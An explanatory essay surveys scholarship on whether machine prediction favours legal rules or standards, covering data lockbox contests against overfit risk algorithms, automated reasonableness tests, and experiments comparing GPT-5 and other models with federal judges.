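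Sentencing gives more reason to worry about who benefits from discretion. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from an algorithm's advice partly according to the defendant's age, job, marital status and race, with longer sentences for Black defendants. Some of these departures may reflect legitimate aims, since a sentencing judge may consider more than risk, but the racial difference is much harder to defend. The algorithm's influence also declined over time, which is some evidence against the common fear that judges will gradually defer to machines.

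A more promising way to combine judges and algorithms may be to divide cases between them by type. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York bail data and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he found that letting an algorithm decide the cases where such mistakes occurred was better than leaving every case to the judges, but that the result of letting it decide every case depended on how one weighed the policy goals. Dividing cases this way is close to Fagan and Levmore's idea of overruling AI in whole areas of law, and judges do not have to spot the machine's mistakes one defendant at a time.

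## How later scholarship has used and disputed the paper

A court has to find out which algorithm predicts best before it can divide cases between judges and algorithms. Fagan and Levmore addressed that problem in a 2021 sequel, which cites the 2019 paper repeatedly, and Fagan then continued the argument alone. Other scholars have tested or challenged the paper's premises without replying to it. Language models have since changed what a machine can do with a standard.

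### Competing algorithms

The sequel starts from *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The state had accused Eric Loomis of taking part in a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the trial court received a report that included a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. It sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that the company treated the program's workings as a trade secret and that he had a right to individual treatment. The state supreme court ruled against him, stressing that the score was only one of several factors in the sentence.

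Fagan and Levmore imagine a cleverer objection, in which Loomis asks for all the state's data, builds a program that predicts better than COMPAS, and points out that his program rates him a low risk. They admit that they found the argument attractive at first.

A defendant who sees all the data can search it for features he happens to share with people who did not reoffend. Suppose he tries 100 irrelevant features, such as the number of digits in his street address, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of seeming to improve the predictions. About five will look useful, and he can submit whichever ones lower his own score. Fagan and Levmore call this deliberate overfitting "retrofitting."

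Fagan and Levmore's remedy is to turn the usual check for overfitting into a contest. The state puts part of the data in a "lockbox" that competitors cannot open, and the program that best predicts the lockbox cases wins. If the defendant's feature passes this test, the state has learned something about who reoffends. They would prefer to open the contest to the public and offer a prize, as companies do on the website Kaggle. A defendant without money could then hope that a law school clinic or an enthusiast would try features that favour him.

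A court might still require the state to show the defendant the cases it used to test its program. Fagan and Levmore would then divide the data into three parts. The state's firm would build its program on the first part, and the state would test it on the second. The defendant would see both of these parts, and the two sides' programs would compete on the third.

A three-way split of the data is hard because, as Fagan and Levmore note, data can be scarce. Only 111 of their Wisconsin reoffenders had served more than five years, so each part would have about 37, and a contest decided by 37 people could easily pick the wrong winner. Later defendants would also need further lockboxes, a difficulty Fagan and Levmore acknowledge. They suggest waiting for new data or binding the first defendant's lawyer to secrecy. The contest therefore works best in fields with plentiful records, which are mostly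 those where the 2019 paper already favoured precise rules.

It also does little to account for change, because the cases in the lockbox are old too. A defendant could argue that they no longer resemble the world he would enter on release. Here Fagan and Levmore cite the 2019 paper's case for combining people and machines, and they expect that in the near future judges will simply decide when to overrule the winning program.

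A judge might do so because the defendant offers a believable theory, for example that people who care for their children have more to lose by reoffending. But people can find a theory for almost anything after the fact. Fagan and Levmore make fun of a hiring committee that notices that its two best professors both went to Columbia, were both 30 when hired and both spent last summer in France, and then looks for candidates who match. They say such committees use "homemade algorithms" that nobody tests. Some judges surely do the same, which weakens the case for falling back on human judgment when a program overfits. A lockbox could test a judge's rules of thumb as easily as it could test a program.

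### How far data can go

The sequel also distinguishes tasks that a machine can do with data alone from tasks that need a theory. Suppose the owner of Holiday Inn sues a new chain called Holiday Hotels over its name. A program can compare the two signs pixel by pixel, and both sides' programs should give about the same score. But the court also has to decide whether travellers would confuse the chains. If it blocks the new name, nobody will see how many would have, so the parties have to use surveys. The value of a survey depends on whether respondents behave like people looking for a hotel.

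Fagan and Levmore call a program that fills such gaps with assumptions a "synthetic algorithm" and say that virtually every use of machine learning in law will require one. That seems too sweeping for traffic law. Drivers travel at many different speeds on the same road, whatever the limit, so the records show what happened at most speeds. Analysts still have to allow for differences between fast and slow drivers, but they are not missing a whole category of results, as they are when defendants are jailed.

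In his 2022 essay, Fagan lists three limits on machine learning in law: small samples, people's reactions to the law, and innovation. He illustrates the second with a dam that Wisconsin builds to protect 2,000 families from floods. Safer land attracts newcomers, so the dam may protect 2,200 families, unless residents who find it ugly move away. Predicting the number from records that predate the dam requires a theory of how people choose where to live. Economists build such theories into structural models, and Fagan accepts that machine learning helps estimate them. But these models can still fail when conditions change. A model might correctly find that larger prison yards reduce violence, but that finding may no longer hold in a pandemic, when prisoners keep their distance whatever the size of the yard.

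Samples look even smaller when compared with the number of possible combinations of variables. According to Fagan, COMPAS uses 137 variables. If each had only two values, there would be 2¹³⁷ combinations, or about 1.7 × 10⁴¹, and each additional variable would double the total. No set of prison records could cover more than a tiny fraction of these, so the analyst must use theory to rule out most of them before the program can learn anything.

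Fagan nevertheless expects machines to take over fairly stable legal fields, and he cites the 2019 paper for the view that many people would welcome this. As a field settles, machines do more of the work and people move on to new fields, where data are scarce again. On this account, the boundary between rules and standards keeps moving but never disappears, contrary to Casey and Niblett's forecast. Fagan's argument shows that prediction will never be perfect, but Casey and Niblett need only the weaker claim that machines will predict better than legislatures and judges. Fagan concedes that where machines do predict better, it may be wise to give them some control over lawmaking.

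Fagan's 2024 article on language models contains a good example of novelty, though he does not present it as one. He expects the models to create work for lawyers in the near term, because courts will have to decide who owns data, the models' output and the prompts that lawyers write, and to deal with malpractice by lawyers who use the models carelessly. There were few past cases on these questions. But Fagan expects the rules to settle as the technology matures, which fits the view that standards are most useful during a transition.

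### When a standard becomes a formula

The 2019 paper treats the choice between a rule and a standard as one that lawmakers make. Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, describes how a standard could turn into something like a rule without anyone enacting one. He examines the test for negligence in American law, which is whether a person acted as a reasonably prudent person would have. Programmers find such language hard to code, but because it is vague, people who want to automate the law can choose the reading that a computer handles most easily.

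One such reading equates reasonable conduct with average conduct. "Drive reasonably" might come to mean "drive no faster than most people on this road", which a machine could work out from traffic sensors without predicting crashes. The statute would still contain a standard, but the judge would no longer have discretion. If most people on the road drove too fast, driving too fast would count as reasonable.

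Sheppard regards averageness as a fringe reading. He expects it to tempt people mainly because it is cheap to automate, and thinks better technology could later bring more mainstream readings back into favour. Fagan and Levmore advise keeping a standard when prediction is poor, but his argument shows that this protects human judgment only if judges and juries go on applying the standard in the ordinary way.

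Sheppard calls Casey and Niblett's forecast "arguably a fanciful account of our legal future", though he considers their work arguably the most important on the subject up to then. He agrees that machines could make it much easier to find out which conduct leads to which results. Like Fagan and Levmore, he warns that there may not be enough data, but he thinks the supply will quite likely grow.

He also identifies a loss that better prediction would not prevent. In American negligence cases, jurors usually decide whether the defendant acted reasonably, so handing that decision to a machine would end a form of democratic participation. Fagan and Levmore compare rules and standards mainly by cost and error, which leaves out the jury's democratic role.

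Even rules can require judgment when someone turns them into code. Sheppard cites an experiment in which 52 programmers had to automate speed limit enforcement. The researchers concluded that seemingly simple laws have subtle features that force programmers to make assumptions. A car that exceeds the limit by one mile per hour for two seconds has broken the law as written, and the programmer has to decide whether the driver gets a ticket.

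### Language models and the shortage of cases

Part of Sheppard's account quickly became outdated. He asked Apple's assistant Siri to set an alarm for "a reasonable wake-up time", and it kept asking him when. He also cited an estimate that machines would need about three decades to make significant progress on the meaning of words, and another three decades for meaning that depends on context. Language models beat that estimate within a few years.

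Language models also weaken Fagan and Levmore's premise that data is scarce. The rule of thumb about 5,000 labelled examples applies to a program that learns one task from examples of that task. A language model is trained on text that includes statutes, judicial opinions and a great deal about ordinary life, so it can apply a legal test to a type of accident that appears in no set of labelled cases.

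The premise that judges can reason about causes and machines cannot has weakened too. Fagan and Levmore noted in a 2021 footnote that machines might acquire this ability. A current language model given a description of a prisoner's knee injury can infer, without data on injured prisoners, that he is less dangerous than his record suggests. Someone still has to supply the information about the injury, and the model's estimate of how much the injury reduces the risk may be wrong.

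Training a language model on more text does not provide data on outcomes that nobody observed. The model can make an informed guess about what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but that guess rests on theory, as it does in Fagan and Levmore's synthetic algorithms. Language models therefore weaken the objection about scarce data much more for questions about what the law requires than for questions about what effects a law will have.

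Scholars still dispute whether AI models can give a standard its content. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) examines whether models can approximate people's judgments of reasonableness in negligence, consent and the meaning of contracts. If they can, a city could estimate what people would consider reasonable riding on a new scooter before the first lawsuit. That would help with the lack of past decisions that limits McGinnis and Wasick's proposal. But the estimate would reflect people's opinions, and in the first months people know little about how the scooters behave on wet cobbles.

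Other researchers have found the models unreliable as interpreters. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested them on the ordinary meaning of legal wording and found that changing the format of the question could produce "wildly different conclusions". Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that the models are not yet fit for judges to use in chambers. This instability is a serious fault in a system that issues microdirectives, since two drivers in the same situation could get different speed limits if the software phrased the question differently for each. Newer models may well be more consistent.

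### Experiments with AI judges

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago provide the most direct evidence on how language models handle rules and standards. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 federal judges. Versions of the case varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

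Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not. The human judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had done the same experiment behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o act more like a judge, but none worked. In a post about the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they concluded that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate them.

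In a second study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran compared rules and standards directly. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case concerned a passenger injured in a road accident while getting a lift from a friend. The accident took place in Kansas or Nebraska, and the judge, who sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, had to decide which state's law governed the claim. Posner and Saran varied whether the judge had to apply a rule or a standard, how sympathetic the parties were, and where the accident happened.

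Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, under both the rule and the standard, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The judges did not always follow the law, and they did so somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, though the difference was not statistically significant.

This result matters for the 2019 paper because Fagan and Levmore recommend standards partly to keep human judgment in the law. If a machine can apply a standard as consistently as it applies a rule, a legislature can adopt a standard and still leave the decisions to a machine. The legislature would avoid committing to a detailed forecast, but nobody would exercise the judgment that Fagan and Levmore wanted for unexpected cases.

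Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error. They acknowledged that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion the standard allows, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been good decisions. Others were plain mistakes in which the judges got the facts or the law wrong, which happened occasionally, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

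The experiments also do not test Fagan and Levmore's main objection. The facts were fixed and legal doctrine supplied an answer, so the models never had to predict what anyone would do. Nothing changed between the cases they had learned from and the case they decided. Their indifference to sympathy also does not show that a model would overlook a relevant fact. A defendant's ruined knee bears on whether he will reoffend, while his likeability does not, though both invite leniency.

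Posner doubts that AI will replace judges soon. He said in the lecture that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, and that courts belong to a complex system of institutions that would be hard to reproduce. He also said that models learn from the "official story" of law, the reasoning in published opinions, which can differ from judges' real motives.

That gap resembles the omitted variables in Fagan and Levmore's account. Sympathy influenced the judges in the war crimes experiment, but judges seldom mention it in their opinions. A model trained on opinions is therefore unlikely to learn how much sympathy matters, even if it is trained on more of them. Its predictions of how real judges will rule will be less accurate than its statements of the law. That is a problem for McGinnis and Wasick's driver, who wants to know how a court will rule, but less of a problem for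 Casey and Niblett, who would prefer to exclude sympathy.

### Cheaper lawsuits

Language models may also change how many cases courts decide, and so how quickly rulings clarify what a standard requires. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, analyses this using the example of Quincy, a used-van buyer. Quincy can pay a lawyer now to write terms for everything that might go wrong, or pay one later if something does. Lawmakers face much the same choice between a rule and a standard. Generative AI makes both options cheaper, so Thompson cannot say in general whether contracts will become more detailed.

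Accidents between strangers are different because the parties have no contract to improve. Thompson expects cheaper lawyers to lead to more lawsuits over these accidents, and more lawsuits to make courts replace inefficient rules sooner. If he is right, a requirement to "ride reasonably" would become clear faster than it used to, and using a standard while the data accumulate would have smaller drawbacks, which would support Fagan and Levmore.

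The prediction, which comes from an economic model, assumes that people challenge inefficient rules more often than efficient ones and that these disputes reach a court. In his lecture, Posner mentioned an AI arbitration platform from the American Arbitration Association and said that AI might catch on first in private arbitration. Arbitrators' decisions are usually private and bind only the parties, so even a growing number of disputes could leave people in later disputes without precedent to consult.
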